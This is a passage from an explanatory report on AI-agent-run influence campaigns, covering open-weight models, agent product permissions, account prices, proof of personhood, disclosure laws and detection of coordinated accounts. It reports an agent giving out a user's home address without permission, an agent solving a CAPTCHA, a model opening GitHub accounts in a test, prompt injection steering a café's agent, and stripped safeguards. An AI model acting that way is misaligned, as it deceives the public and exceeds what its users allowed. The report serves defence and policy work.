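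A campaign also needs only a model that can do the job, and that standard doesn't rise when developers release better models. Mythos 5.1 scored close to the maximum on Anthropic's campaign test in September 2026. If open models reach the same level 6 to 12 months later, a comparable agent will become available for anyone to download between March and September 2027. Closed models' lead therefore gives platforms only a limited time to prepare.

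#### Whether anyone can remove the safeguards

Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia point out that the technique for removing a model's safety training is public and takes little expertise. *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a partial reprint of the *New York Times* investigation, reports that the operators had turned off the safeguards in most of the agent campaigns. Some operators may not need to, since the unmodified DeepSeek-R1 readily wrote misinformation when asked.

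#### Whether campaign runners will switch

Some groups have switched to open models, but many had not by late 2026. Russian and Iranian groups used ChatGPT in the two campaigns that OpenAI exposed that October. The two Chinese groups in its June report also used ChatGPT, even though Chinese law enforcement reportedly favours locally run Chinese models. OpenAI called it "ironic" that they had used American AI to criticise American AI, and said it couldn't tell why they had chosen an American model.

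These cases show that the switch is incomplete, but they don't show whether 10% or 90% of campaigns have moved, because OpenAI can find only the groups that use its models.

Evidence from outside the AI companies is more useful here. Two Six Technologies, a contractor, studied inauthentic accounts on X from 2024 to 2026. It counted 5,000 to 11,000 active accounts each for China and Russia. Their number had not increased much, and they were posting half as much as before. The company concluded that hostile groups were reusing old accounts and not widely using agents to create new ones. The groups may lack the skill, or X's defences may be good enough to stop them. Either way, most had not yet moved to the kind of campaign that *The New York Times* described. The study is weaker evidence about who writes the posts, since an old account can easily publish text from a private model.

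#### Whether they lose much by switching

OpenAI and Anthropic block access from Russia, China and Iran, yet users there get around the block and risk exposure each time. They evidently think a closed model is worth the effort and risk, perhaps because it writes more natural English or is more convenient. But the person who finds ChatGPT convenient for writing a report may not be the one who suffers when OpenAI exposes the operation, so an organisation with stricter managers might switch to an open model and lose little.

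Running a large model privately also takes money and skill. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, which at one byte each take up 671 gigabytes of memory, more than eight 80-gigabyte data-centre chips can hold. A government can afford the hardware. A small marketing firm would probably rent it or use a smaller model, which would be adequate for short comments but less reliable as an agent.

US officials and researchers called the first campaigns run by agents on open models crude, but the models may not have been the main problem. A better model could not have fixed IntelEye's trouble with dead accounts, and the Iranian campaign still built a sizeable following. Another Iranian operation, which used ChatGPT, placed almost 100 articles under the names of invented journalists, and many of the articles drew little reaction. The two campaigns are too different to compare fairly, but they don't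 suggest that giving up ChatGPT makes a campaign fail.

#### Why monitoring is still worth doing

Even if most campaign runners switch to open models, monitoring can still catch organisations whose staff sometimes use monitored services, as the Chinese progress reports showed. Suppose each of an organisation's 300 operators has a 1% chance per year of doing something similarly revealing on a monitored service. If their mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is about 95% (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). For a firm with three employees, it is only 3%. Monitoring may therefore remain useful for longer against large state programmes than against small commercial ones, although a strict ban on outside tools would considerably lower the 95% figure.

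A developer can also use what it learns to help find accounts that never used its model. The progress report led OpenAI to the anti-Takaichi campaign's posts, even though OpenAI found that their text didn't appear to come from ChatGPT. If monitoring forces a campaign runner to accept a weaker agent for even six months, that period could cover an entire election.

Its value will probably decline, though. As private models improve, careful operators will have less reason to risk using a monitored one, and those whom developers catch will increasingly be the careless ones. Published cases could then make campaigns look more amateurish than they are.

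### What developers and hosts of open models can still do

A developer has the most control over an open model before releasing it, because it can't recall the copies. It can test the model with its safeguards removed, as a campaign runner would use it, and then decide whether to publish the parameters. OpenAI did this for biology and hacking before it released its gpt-oss open-weight models in August 2025. A developer could also test whether a model can run a simulated influence campaign. If the model could run most of the campaign alone, the developer could offer it only through its own monitored service, at least until platforms had time to prepare.

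Removing dangerous material from the training data is less promising against sock puppets and astroturfing than against weapons. A model that has never read about a rare laboratory technique may be unable to explain it, but a model that can write a convincing complaint for a real tenant can also write one for an invented tenant. No developer could remove the ability to write such complaints without ruining the model for ordinary use.

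Developers can help platforms recognise their models' writing. Since agents with the same goal tend to write alike, as they did in the simulation by Orlando and colleagues, the developer of an open model could generate thousands of posts from typical campaign instructions and give them to platforms to train their detectors. An operator who retrained the model or told it to vary its style would weaken this method, but many wouldn't bother.

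Many people who use open models send their requests to a hosting company that runs the model for them. Such a company can keep records, look for linked accounts and share indicators, just as Anthropic does. If only the largest hosts did so, campaign runners would move to the others, so the model's developer could make basic monitoring a condition of its licence for commercial hosts. A company that only rents out computers knows who pays the bill but usually can't see what the model writes, and inspecting every customer's machine would be much more intrusive than scanning requests to a chatbot. It can still verify large customers' identities and respond when a platform traces a network of fake accounts to its servers.

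Websites that distribute models can take down versions advertised as having no safeguards, or require users to identify themselves before downloading them. Either measure would inconvenience a small marketing firm more than a government, which could remove the safeguards itself. It would also hinder researchers who use such models to study misuse, so sites would need a way to give them access.

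## Limits on posting and proof of who is behind an account

A marketing firm that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can ignore AI developers' restrictions, but it still needs 200 accounts to pose as 200 people. Agent products and platforms can limit what each account does, and identity checks can make accounts harder to get. The limits depend on the identity checks, because a cap of five posts a day does little to restrain a firm that can open another account for ten cents.

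### What agent products allow

Many people now use agents as consumer products that operate a browser or connected apps on their behalf. The main controls appear in Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* and Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*:

| Action | Claude in Chrome | ChatGPT's cloud browser | Gemini's auto browse |
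|---|---|---|---|
| Opening an account | Prohibited in every mode | Confirmation before commitments that involve an account | May ask the user to take over |
| Logging in | Needs permission to enter sensitive information | The user types the password, and the session then persists | Can use saved passwords, with permission |
| Posting | Approval depends on the mode | Confirmation before actions that are hard to reverse, such as bookings and payments | Aims to ask before sending communications or submitting forms |

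Anthropic's ban on opening accounts would inconvenience the marketing firm most, since an employee would have to open all 200 accounts by hand or buy them. But the ban applies to the browser product, not to the model. Mythos 5 opened several GitHub accounts during AISI's hacking test, and the browser product's rules don't automatically apply to agents that customers build on Claude models.

A human login proves only that someone with the password was present once. OpenAI, for example, has the user enter the password and any security code in a form that the model can't see, but the agent can then keep using the account until the session expires.

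#### Approval before posting

Approval mainly protects the agent's owner. The marketing firm wants the fake comments, so its employee will approve them, and approving 1,000 a day takes only 83 minutes at five seconds each. Approval does more for the café whose agent has read a planted instruction, because the owner sees the strange post about the council before the public does. If the flat company's agent invented supporters unprompted, approval would also help, because someone at the company would have to agree to a post in the name of a resident who doesn't exist.

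Automatic checks have the same bias. Google's *Chrome Security* describes a separate model, the User Alignment Critic, that vets each action before it reaches the browser. Google built it to resist prompt injection. It will probably stop the café's planted post, which the owner never wanted, but it is unlikely to stop the marketing firm's posts, because the user asked for them. For those, Google relies on a different safeguard that tries to recognise prohibited tasks.

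Users can often turn approval off. Claude in Chrome has a mode called "Skip all approvals", in which there are no automatic checks on the agent's actions. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists comments and messages among the actions that may need extra review in connected apps, but people with personal accounts can sometimes choose "Always allow".

The newest agents act with less prompting, so their defaults matter more. OpenAI launched its personal agents, called dots, in September 2026. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026), each dot has its own cloud computer and browser. When it does unrequested research, it has only read-only tools, so it can't send messages or control a browser. Later actions go through separate checks. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) adds that users can set custom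 rules. Read-only research is a sensible default against an agent that drifts into deception, because the agent can't immediately act on a bad idea.

Meta's agent, Muse, connects to Facebook and Instagram, according to AInauten's *Meta Introduces Muse, an A.I. Agent That Can Send Your Emails*. TechSpot reports that Muse gave a user's home address to someone on Facebook Marketplace without permission and invited them over. An agent that can make that mistake could also post an opinion its user doesn't hold.

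#### Limits on accounts and tasks

Limiting an agent to one account per service would stop it from running many sock puppets on the same platform, but not all of these products impose such a limit. OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT* explains how to connect a second account to the same app where the app supports it. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* that users would soon be able to control several dots.

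Such a limit would also hurt public relations agencies and the nurse with a pseudonym. A better rule would stop an agent from making a user's accounts reply to, endorse or repost one another unless the accounts openly share an owner. The product can check this easily because the user has connected the accounts to it. A user could still split the accounts between two products, so the rule would do more to prevent accidents and careless misuse than to stop a determined firm.

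Google limits auto browse to 20 requests a day on one paid plan and 200 on a more expensive one. These caps apply to tasks rather than posts, so if a single request could cover five comments, one subscriber on the more expensive plan could reach the marketing firm's 1,000 a day. A cap on public posts would be more useful here and would hardly affect someone who uses an agent to book restaurants.

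Google also marks the sites Gemini visited with an icon in the user's Chrome history. The café's owner could use a record like this to show that an agent made the offending post and to find the page that misled it. The record is weaker evidence against a dishonest owner, who can delete the history.

### Why caps need scarce accounts

Platforms have their own posting limits. For years, X's help pages listed a maximum of 2,400 posts a day per account, more than twice the 1,000 comments the marketing firm needs for its whole campaign. The firm could post them all from one account without reaching the cap, but it needs 200 accounts to make the comments look like the work of 200 people. A generous cap on posts therefore restricts spam much more than astroturfing.

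Platforms also control the application programming interfaces (APIs) that software uses to post and send messages. According to Meta's *Overview for the Messenger Platform*, software can send messages for a Facebook page only after one of the page's administrators grants permission. Default access covers only the data of people with a role on the app or page. In *Instagram Messaging*, Meta tells developers of automated messaging apps to submit a screen recording showing reviewers how the app works. A bakery that automates its replies this way has a named administrator and uses a reviewed app.

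An agent that clicks through the ordinary website avoids all this. Many sites try to block such agents with CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for machines. A tester for Learn Prompting's *ChatGPT Can Book and Browse While Signed In As You* found that ChatGPT paused at one CAPTCHA, asked whether to continue and then completed it. One success doesn't establish a success rate, but it shows that a solved CAPTCHA is poor proof that a user is human.

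#### The arithmetic

Suppose a campaign wants *N* posts a day, the platform allows *c* posts per account and each account costs *p*. The campaign needs *N*/*c* accounts and must pay

(*N*/*c*) × *p*

The marketing firm wants 1,000 posts a day. With illustrative prices of $0.30 and $30 per account, it would pay:

| Daily cap per account | Accounts needed | Cost at $0.30 each | Cost at $30 each |
|---|---|---|---|
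| 20 posts | 50 | $15 | $1,500 |
| 5 posts | 200 | $60 | $6,000 |

Tightening a posting cap without making accounts scarcer mostly annoys a platform's own users. Cutting the cap from 20 posts a day to five quadruples a campaign's costs, whether accounts are cheap or expensive. With cheap accounts that adds only $45, which people running a campaign wouldn't notice, while honest users who post heavily lose up to 15 posts a day. With expensive accounts it adds $4,500.

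Removing accounts multiplies the firm's costs because it has to replace them. If each account lasts six days, a 30-day campaign with 200 personas needs five sets of accounts. The bill rises to $300 at 30 cents per account and $30,000 at $30 per account. Detection and scarcity therefore strengthen each other, and detection alone achieves little when a replacement costs 30 cents.

#### What accounts really cost

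Real prices are much closer to $0.30 than to $30. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks what vendors charge for phone verification. It covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms, according to *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), the study that introduced it. The University of Cambridge gives these global averages for the year to July 2025:

| Platform | Price per verification | Price of 200 |
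|---|---|---|
| Shopify | $0.08 | $16 |
| X, Instagram | $0.10 | $20 |
| TikTok, LinkedIn | $0.11 | $22 |
| Amazon | $0.12 | $24 |
| Telegram | $0.89 | $178 |
| WhatsApp | $1.02 | $204 |

Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers, told The Jerusalem Post that the costs were "absolutely trivial".

A working account costs more than this, because the price covers only a verification code, not an account with a history. With the worse of the two vendors the Cambridge researchers tried, only 21% of attempts succeeded. If a vendor with that success rate charged for every attempt, the American average of $0.26 would rise to about $1.24 per success. IntelEye's agents could use only about one in ten of the accounts the company bought. Even at ten times the price, the marketing firm would pay at most a few hundred dollars for 200 accounts on X.

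Vendors that use virtual numbers tend to fail more because many platforms block them. Numbers from physical SIM cards work better but require banks of phones, so verifications are more expensive where SIM cards are, as in Japan and in Australia, where the average price was $3.24. Governments can influence this market. In April 2025, the UK passed a law against SIM farms, which hold thousands of cards for verifying accounts. After Russia banned third parties from registering accounts, vendors stopped selling verifications with Russian numbers, though firms in Russia kept selling numbers from other countries.

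Strict rules in one country can't protect it for long if accounts can cross borders. Someone can register a Facebook account where it is cheap to do so and use it to post about politics in a country where registration is expensive. WhatsApp and Telegram show users' phone numbers, so a campaign needs local numbers. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, average account prices rose by 15% on WhatsApp and 12% on Telegram. Researchers suspect that influence operations caused the rise. They found no such link between elections and prices on Facebook or Instagram. Japanese SIM rules therefore probably protect a Japanese WhatsApp group better than a Japanese Facebook page.

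A campaign can also buy likes or comments from people who already have accounts instead of creating its own. NATO StratCom COE's *Social Media Manipulation*, the sixth in a yearly series of tests, found that such services were still widely available across platforms. The researchers bought engagement for fake, non-political posts and measured how well platforms detected and removed it.

Schroeder and colleagues suggest "symbolic subscription fees" to deter networks of bots. X tried something like this in 2023, when it charged new users in New Zealand and the Philippines $1 a year to post. A dollar per account would add only $200 to the marketing firm's bill, but the firm would also need payment cards that didn't all lead back to it, which could be a bigger obstacle than the money.

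Price alone won't stop a rich client. A company with several hundred holiday flats can easily spend $6,000 to defeat a rule that threatens its business. It would have more trouble hiring 200 people who will all keep quiet, so the more promising identity tools try to tie accounts to people.

### What each identity tool proves

A phone check proves that someone could receive a text at a given number when the check was made. One SIM card can verify accounts on hundreds of platforms, and the person holding it may be a vendor in another country.

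An identity document check is stronger. The user photographs a passport or driving licence and often takes a live selfie, and the checking company compares the faces. If the check works, it shows that a real person with a genuine document was present when the account opened. But the company knows the user's legal name, and possibly which site they were joining.

#### Proof of personhood

People can prove they are human without giving their names. Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues (2024) proposed a credential for this in *Personhood credentials*. An issuer must give each person at most one credential, and neither the issuer nor the websites must be able to use it to trace the person's activity, even if they work together.

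In a typical design, the user first proves to an issuer, perhaps a government office, that they are a person who hasn't enrolled before. Their phone creates a secret number, *s*, and the issuer certifies it without learning it. When the user joins a website, the phone calculates a pseudonym

*n* = *H*(*s*, website)

where *H* is a hash function, a calculation that is easy to do and practically impossible to reverse. The phone also produces a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the website that the pseudonym comes from a certified secret without revealing the secret. If the same person tries to join again, the calculation gives the same pseudonym and the website can refuse. On another website it gives an unrelated pseudonym, so the two sites can't match their users.

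Under a strict version of this rule, a marketing firm with three employees gets three accounts, but the nurse gets only one. A website could instead let each person create up to *k* pseudonyms by adding a counter from 1 to *k* to the calculation. With *k* = 2, the nurse can have her second account without the website knowing that it is hers, and the firm needs 100 people for its 200 residents. The same privacy would hide the connection if she used her accounts to pose as two people who agree with each other.

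The best-known deployed system is World ID, from Tools for Humanity, a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Its device, the Orb, photographs a person's irises and turns the pattern into a code. The system compares the code with those of people who have already enrolled, and iris patterns are distinctive enough for this to work even among many millions of people. Zero-knowledge proofs let users show they have enrolled without identifying themselves. Users still have to trust the Orb, because a compromised device could enrol people who don't exist.

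#### Signatures for agents

Agents can also identify themselves to websites. *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* describes how OpenAI's cloud browser does this with a system called Web Bot Auth. OpenAI signs each request with a private cryptographic key and publishes the matching public key. The website, or a security company it uses, such as Cloudflare or Akamai, checks the signature with the public key. A valid signature shows that the request came from ChatGPT, because producing one requires the private key.

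The signature on a ChatGPT agent's web request doesn't identify the customer who sent the agent. Its three headers contain the signature, information on how to check it, and the address chatgpt.com. If a site receives 200 signed requests to post comments on a local proposal, they could come from 200 residents or from one marketing firm. A missing signature doesn't prove that a human is present either, since a campaign's own agent can leave it out.

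Developers of honest agents may also have little incentive to add a signature if it only makes the agents easier to turn away. Amazon blocked Muse's attempts to shop, arguing that the agent hadn't identified itself properly, but TechSpot reports that Amazon is also working to block agents from Google and OpenAI. Platforms could give developers a reason to sign their agents by allowing signed agents access that they deny to unidentified software.

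### Rented identities, stolen credentials and delegation

#### Renting real people

None of these tools can stop a real person from passing a check and handing the account to someone else. In 2023, press reports described buyers in China paying around $30 or less for World IDs belonging to people in countries such as Cambodia and Kenya. If $30 became the normal price, the marketing firm could get 200 personas for $6,000.

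Proof of personhood would still make sock-puppet networks harder to run. A SIM farm can sell as many numbers as it has cards, but each person has only one credential and can rent it to only one campaign on the same website. A firm that wanted 200 accounts on one website would therefore have to recruit 200 people. If each had an independent 1% chance of telling a journalist, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 87% (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). The real chance could be much lower, because people recruited through a distant broker might not know enough to expose anyone.

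Governments can hire people on a larger scale. From 2007 until August 2012, South Korean law required users of large websites to verify their real names before posting. The country's intelligence service confirmed in a 2017 internal inquiry that, during much of the same period, it had run up to 30 teams, including paid civilians, who posted to sway voters before the December 2012 presidential election. The law did little to stop them because they were real people with names they could verify.

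The 200 paid students would pass every check as well.

#### Stealing credentials

Checks made only at sign-up don't stop people from using stolen accounts, because the real owner has already passed them. Schroeder and colleagues recommend adopting passkeys faster. These replace passwords with a cryptographic key on the user's device. A criminal can't trick someone into typing a passkey into a fake website, so passkeys remove one of the most common ways to take over an account. Schroeder and colleagues also propose periodic reverification, so that a buyer or thief would need the original owner again every few months. A buyer would then have to keep dealing with the seller, who could raise the price.

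Neither measure protects the café's agent from a planted instruction, because the agent is already logged in and any signature on its requests is valid. A platform could ask the owner to confirm unusual posts, but many people use an agent to avoid having to approve things themselves.

#### A real person who delegates

The hardest and most ordinary case is residents using personal agents to send their own objections. If 5,000 residents each ask an agent to object to the cap, a rule against automation would silence 5,000 real people. Proof of personhood would show the council that 5,000 distinct people are behind the messages, but not that they wrote or even read them.

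Adler and colleagues suggest that people could use their credentials to vouch for agents. If a message also carried a signature, the council would know that it came from a ChatGPT agent acting for one distinct person, without learning that person's name. The council still wouldn't know whether the agents' supplier had steered the drafts. On Moltbook, readers could see that 300 agents belonged to one owner if the site grouped agents by the owner's pseudonym. This wouldn't work if the site let each person create unlimited pseudonyms that couldn't be linked to each other.

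### Objections to identity checks

#### Privacy

A service that collects passports or iris codes gives hackers a reason to target it, and a person can't replace an iris after a leak. In July 2011, while South Korea's real-name law was in force, hackers stole the personal data of about 35 million users of the popular websites Cyworld and Nate. The country's Constitutional Court struck down the law the following year because its benefits didn't justify the restriction on speech. Spain's data-protection authority ordered World ID's operator to stop collecting biometric data in March 2024, and in May 2025 a court in Kenya ordered the deletion of data collected there.

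Supporters reply that zero-knowledge proofs avoid the need for a central file linking names to accounts. In *Zero Knowledge Proofs Aren't Age Verification Silver Bullets*, Daly Barnett (2026) argues that they are not a complete answer in the related debate about age checks, which about half of US states now require on some websites. The cryptography protects only the proof, so a website can still record a visitor's network address or device. Once users are used to proving things about themselves, it can also ask for more information than it needs. A rule limiting what websites may request is therefore as important as the cryptography.

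#### Exclusion

Schroeder and colleagues point out that millions of people online have no identification. Others can't get to an enrolment office or don't own a suitable phone. An identity check that excludes these people is unfair to them and can also distort the count it was supposed to protect.

Of the 300 real residents who commented on the council's page, 180 (60%) support the cap. Suppose the council counts only verified residents, and 40% of supporters and 60% of opponents manage to verify, perhaps because tenants move often and lack proof of address. The count is then 72 for and 72 against. The council has removed all 200 fake residents but still underestimates support by ten percentage points. This is more accurate than the 36% support it would count with the fake residents included, but it would be hard to justify to the 108 supporters whose comments no longer count.

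The council could narrow the gap by offering several ways to verify, including in person at a library or by a letter sent to the resident's home. It could also keep unverified comments visible and report the number of verified and unverified comments separately. Councillors would see both counts and could still read an argument from an unverified tenant.

#### Danger to dissidents

A real-name rule may keep out some bots, but it also helps a government identify and arrest its critics. Verified-yet-anonymous posting, which Schroeder and colleagues also recommend, lets an activist prove that she is a single real person without revealing her identity. It works only if the issuer can't connect her credential to her posts. A government that issues the credentials can also refuse one to a known critic or require everyone to enrol through equipment it controls. Independent issuers would reduce that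 power, but each extra issuer makes it easier for somebody to obtain two credentials, unless the issuers share a way to detect duplicates.

These objections are strong enough to rule out a universal real-name requirement, especially since a campaign with money can pay people to use their names. They are weaker against an optional credential in places where the number of participants affects the outcome, such as a council consultation, a petition or a page of product reviews. Fake crowds are also most likely to work there. The nurse can keep an unverified account for describing her ward and use a credential when she signs the petition.

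### What disclosure laws require

Unlike identity checks, most disclosure laws require an account to reveal that it is automated but not who runs it.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required disclosure of AI use in many cases since 2 August 2026. Providers of AI systems designed to interact directly with people must ensure that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Providers must also mark generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. Organisations that use AI must label deepfakes, as well as generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. For a large company, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

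The text rule makes an exception if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. If the holiday flats were in Lisbon, the marketing firm could argue that its employee had reviewed every comment. The firm would still find it hard to claim editorial responsibility for a comment while pretending that a retired bus driver wrote it. But if it managed to do both, this rule would not require it to label the text as AI-generated. Article 50 would not apply at all to a person who wrote the same 200 comments by hand.

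American state laws are narrower. California's bot disclosure law, in force since July 2019, makes it illegal to use a bot to deceive someone in California about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote in an election. Several limits reduce its reach:

- It covers only accounts whose actions or posts are all, or almost all, automated.
- It applies only on sites with at least 10 million monthly American visitors.
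- It doesn't require platforms to look for bots.
- It protects a bot's operator who clearly discloses that the account is a bot.

The law would cover an automated account that posed as a customer and praised the bakery to its neighbours, at least on a large platform. It probably wouldn't cover the campaign against the cap if that took place in California, because a vote by councillors isn't an election. If the cap were on the ballot, the firm might still avoid the law by having people post what the agents wrote.

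Other states mainly protect consumers. Utah requires businesses to disclose that a customer is dealing with generative AI if the customer clearly asks. Maine forbids businesses to use chatbots in a way that could make consumers think they are talking to a person, unless the business clearly tells them they are not.

In an early version of their paper, Schroeder and colleagues proposed that companies disclose within 24 hours whether the entities interacting with users are human or automated. This would put more responsibility on the companies. They could label their own chatbots within a day, but they would have to identify other people's agents before labelling them, and a company that mistook a real resident for an agent would wrongly label her as automated to her neighbours.

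Even with full compliance, the councillor wouldn't know that one firm ran all 200 labelled accounts. Rules against fake endorsements address the deception more directly. Since October 2024, a US Federal Trade Commission rule has banned fake consumer reviews, whether a person or an AI wrote them, and the knowing sale of fake followers and views for commercial purposes. Britain banned fake reviews in April 2025. The agency that invented 50 bakery customers is breaking the law under either set of rules, but neither is aimed at invented residents with opinions about a council vote.

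Foreign intelligence services will ignore all of these laws. A marketing firm with an office, a bank account and a client who fears bad publicity has more to lose from breaking them, and so does a company that sells agent software to such firms. A law requiring anyone who pays for a public campaign to disclose the payment would also cover the flat company, whether it used agents, students or its own staff.

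## How platforms find coordinated accounts

Each of the marketing firm's 200 "residents" can look ordinary, with a name, a picture, a verified phone number and opinions that many real people share. To find them, the platform has to compare accounts and look for signs of coordination. AI-written text removes the most obvious sign, identical wording. Other signs often remain, though only the platform can see some of them.

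### Building a similarity network

Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, set out the general method that most later research follows. An investigator starts with a guess about what the accounts might have in common. It could be content, such as links and images, or activity, such as posting times, or identity, such as names and creation dates. The investigator then:

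1. records how often each account did each thing, such as sharing a particular link;
2. gives more weight to rare actions, because two strangers often share a popular link but seldom an obscure one;
3. calculates how similar each pair of accounts is;
4. keeps only the strongest connections;
5. examines the groups of accounts that are still connected.

#### An example with four accounts

Suppose 1,000 accounts are discussing the cap on short lets. Of these, 500 have shared the council's consultation page, 250 a newspaper story, 20 a page from a football forum and four an obscure report on the benefits of short lets. A common way to weight each link, which Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, also use, is

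ln(1 + *N*/*n*)

where *N* is the number of accounts and *n* is the number that shared the link. The council page gets a weight of 1.1, the newspaper story 1.6, the forum page 3.9 and the obscure report 5.5. Accounts A and B are the firm's personas, and C and D are real residents. They shared the links this many times:

| Account | Council page | Newspaper story | Forum page | Obscure report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
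| A (persona) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| B (persona) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C (resident) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D (resident) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying each count by the link's weight gives every account a list of four numbers. A's list is (1.1, 0, 0, 11.1) and B's is (0, 1.6, 0, 11.1). As in the study by Orlando and colleagues, the similarity of two accounts is the cosine of the angle between their lists. It is 0 when the accounts have no link in common.

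| Pair | Similarity without weights | Similarity with weights |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| C and D | 0.91 | 0.57 |
| One persona and one resident | 0.18 to 0.40 | 0.05 to 0.09 |

Without the weights, the two real residents would be the most suspicious pair, but with them, a threshold of 0.7 leaves only the connection between A and B. The investigator would next look at the other two accounts that shared the obscure report and might find more of the firm's personas.

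Pacheco and colleagues suggest setting the threshold to keep only a top percentage of the connections, which misses some campaign accounts but produces fewer false alarms. An investigator can also build a separate network for each kind of behaviour and merge them. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) combined five networks, based on reposts, hashtags, links, vocabulary and images. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) adapted the method to video, where accounts may reuse footage or repeat similar speech.

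#### Busy accounts look alike by chance

Two people who post all day will share many of the same popular things even if they have never heard of each other. Silva and colleagues therefore ask how similar a pair would be if it shared things at random. They keep each account's level of activity and each item's popularity, mix up who shared what, and draw 100,000 random similarities for a pair that active. If *β* of these are at least as high as the real similarity, the pair's p-value is

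(1 + *β*) / (1 + 100,000)

A small p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce so much overlap. In data from a Cuban influence operation, two pairs of accounts had almost the same hashtag similarity, about 0.74. The p-value was below 0.01 for the less active pair and above 0.9 for the more active pair, whose overlap was less than chance would usually produce. A fixed similarity threshold of 0.7 would have flagged both pairs.

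Silva and colleagues combined these p-values for reposts, hashtags and links and tested the results on nine state-backed operations. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen campaign account gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. The best version averaged about 0.75, but its scores varied widely between operations. It scored 1.00 on a Venezuelan operation, 0.97 on the Cuban one and 0.34 on one of the Iranian ones, where it tended to rank ordinary users as more suspicious than campaign accounts.

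These scores also cover only about half of the roughly 9,800 campaign accounts in the nine operations, because the rest shared too few reposts, hashtags or links for the method to judge. A persona that mostly writes its own comments would often escape this version of the test, which is a serious weakness because an agent can write comments for almost nothing.

### What varied wording hides

In *TeleTwin* (2026), Antonakaki and Ioannidis tested how well five kinds of detector detect AI-written campaigns. They collected real messages from up to 195 public Telegram channels covering the conflicts in Gaza and Iran, then planted fictional campaigns of 5 to 20 channels in a copy of the data, so they knew which channels belonged to each campaign. They posted nothing on Telegram. Each planted channel published ten ordinary posts a day as cover, plus either one or four posts that pushed the campaign's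 message.

| What the detector compares | AUC in an easy case | AUC in a harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 when every channel posted the same words | 0.36 to 0.53 when each had its own wording |
| Shared links | 1.00 when posts carried a common link | About 0.5 when they carried none |
| Posting times | 0.95 to 0.97 when channels posted within five minutes of each other | 0.42 to 0.54 when they posted over six hours |
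| Similar words | 0.86 to 0.93 for reworded claims about named organisations | 0.74 to 0.80 for vague claims without distinctive names |
| Similar meaning | 1.00 at four campaign posts a day | 0.87 to 0.94 at one a day with vague claims |

The detector that compares meaning can match posts that share no words, and it matched Russian posts with English ones. Rewording alone therefore doesn't hide a campaign that repeats its message often.

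The method would be of little use to an investigator looking for quiet campaigns, despite its respectable scores on them. At most one of the ten channels ranked most suspicious belonged to the campaign. The rest were real channels that resembled each other even more than the planted ones did, such as news aggregators that relay stories from the same agencies. The planted channels also had only two weeks of history and used text from a fairly old open-weight model, so a campaign with a longer history and a newer model might be harder to detect.

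### Signals that remain

Alethea's *PromptPasta* (2025) describes a real network of at least 400 accounts on X that used language models to praise members of the Trump administration. The accounts posted only replies to larger accounts, usually within 5 to 15 minutes, and varied their wording each time. Together they averaged about 390 posts a day, or roughly one each. Alethea sells software for detecting online manipulation. The software easily matches copied text but had more trouble linking these accounts.

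The operators had taken less trouble with everything else:

- They had created most of the accounts in batches on the same dates, and no major event explained the sudden interest in joining X.
- Many profile pictures came from other people's accounts or stock photo sites, and some accounts shared the same picture.
- The accounts posted mainly between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m. Eastern time and hardly ever at weekends.
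- Replies about the White House press secretary kept calling her "honest" and "transparent".

One account even posted what looked like a chatbot's error message, which Alethea reproduced word for word with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The models also made the accounts inconsistent in a new way. About 140 of the accounts had called for the release of files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. When the Justice Department said in July 2025 that it would not publish a "client list", some defended the decision and others attacked it. Alethea thinks the models were responding to the news instead of following a script. If so, an investigator who looks only for accounts that all take the same political position could miss part of an agent-run network.

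None of the surviving signals proves anything on its own, and Alethea didn't identify who ran the network. X suspended at least 70 of the accounts during the investigation, which suggests most were still active when Alethea published its findings.

Different signals are visible to different people:

| Coordination signal | Effect of varied AI text | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Identical wording | Disappears | Anyone who can collect the posts |
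| Similar meaning | Remains if accounts repeat the message often | Anyone who can collect the posts |
| Timing | Unchanged | Anyone who can collect the posts |
| Shared links | Unchanged | Anyone who can collect the posts |
| Creation dates, names and pictures | Unchanged | Anyone, if the platform displays them |
| Order in which accounts take up new claims | May remain | Anyone who can follow the accounts for weeks |
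| Infrastructure, such as phone numbers, devices and network addresses | Unchanged | The platform |

The French agency's sites published near-identical articles within three minutes of each other, and that timing linked them. Shared names can also link accounts. Pacheco and colleagues found six Twitter accounts that took turns using seven names, including @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt, apparently to raise money from both sides.

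The order in which accounts make claims is a less familiar signal. If the firm's personas all discuss tourism jobs in the first week, rents in the second and the council's incompetence in the third, they follow a sequence that real residents would be unlikely to share, even if each comment is worded differently. In one test, Pacheco and colleagues looked for accounts that used hashtags in the same order. Agents that plan together, as they did in the simulation by Orlando and colleagues, may produce a similar pattern.

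Campaigns can avoid some of these signals, but doing so makes them less effective or harder to run. A campaign that stops sharing links can't easily send readers to a petition. If the firm's personas each post once a day instead of five times, they are harder to detect, but the firm needs 1,000 accounts instead of 200 to produce the same number of comments. The campaign may also lose much of its effect, as infrequent posters did in the simulation by He and colleagues. Detection is therefore useful even when campaigns evade it by avoiding links or posting less often.

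### Detecting AI-written accounts

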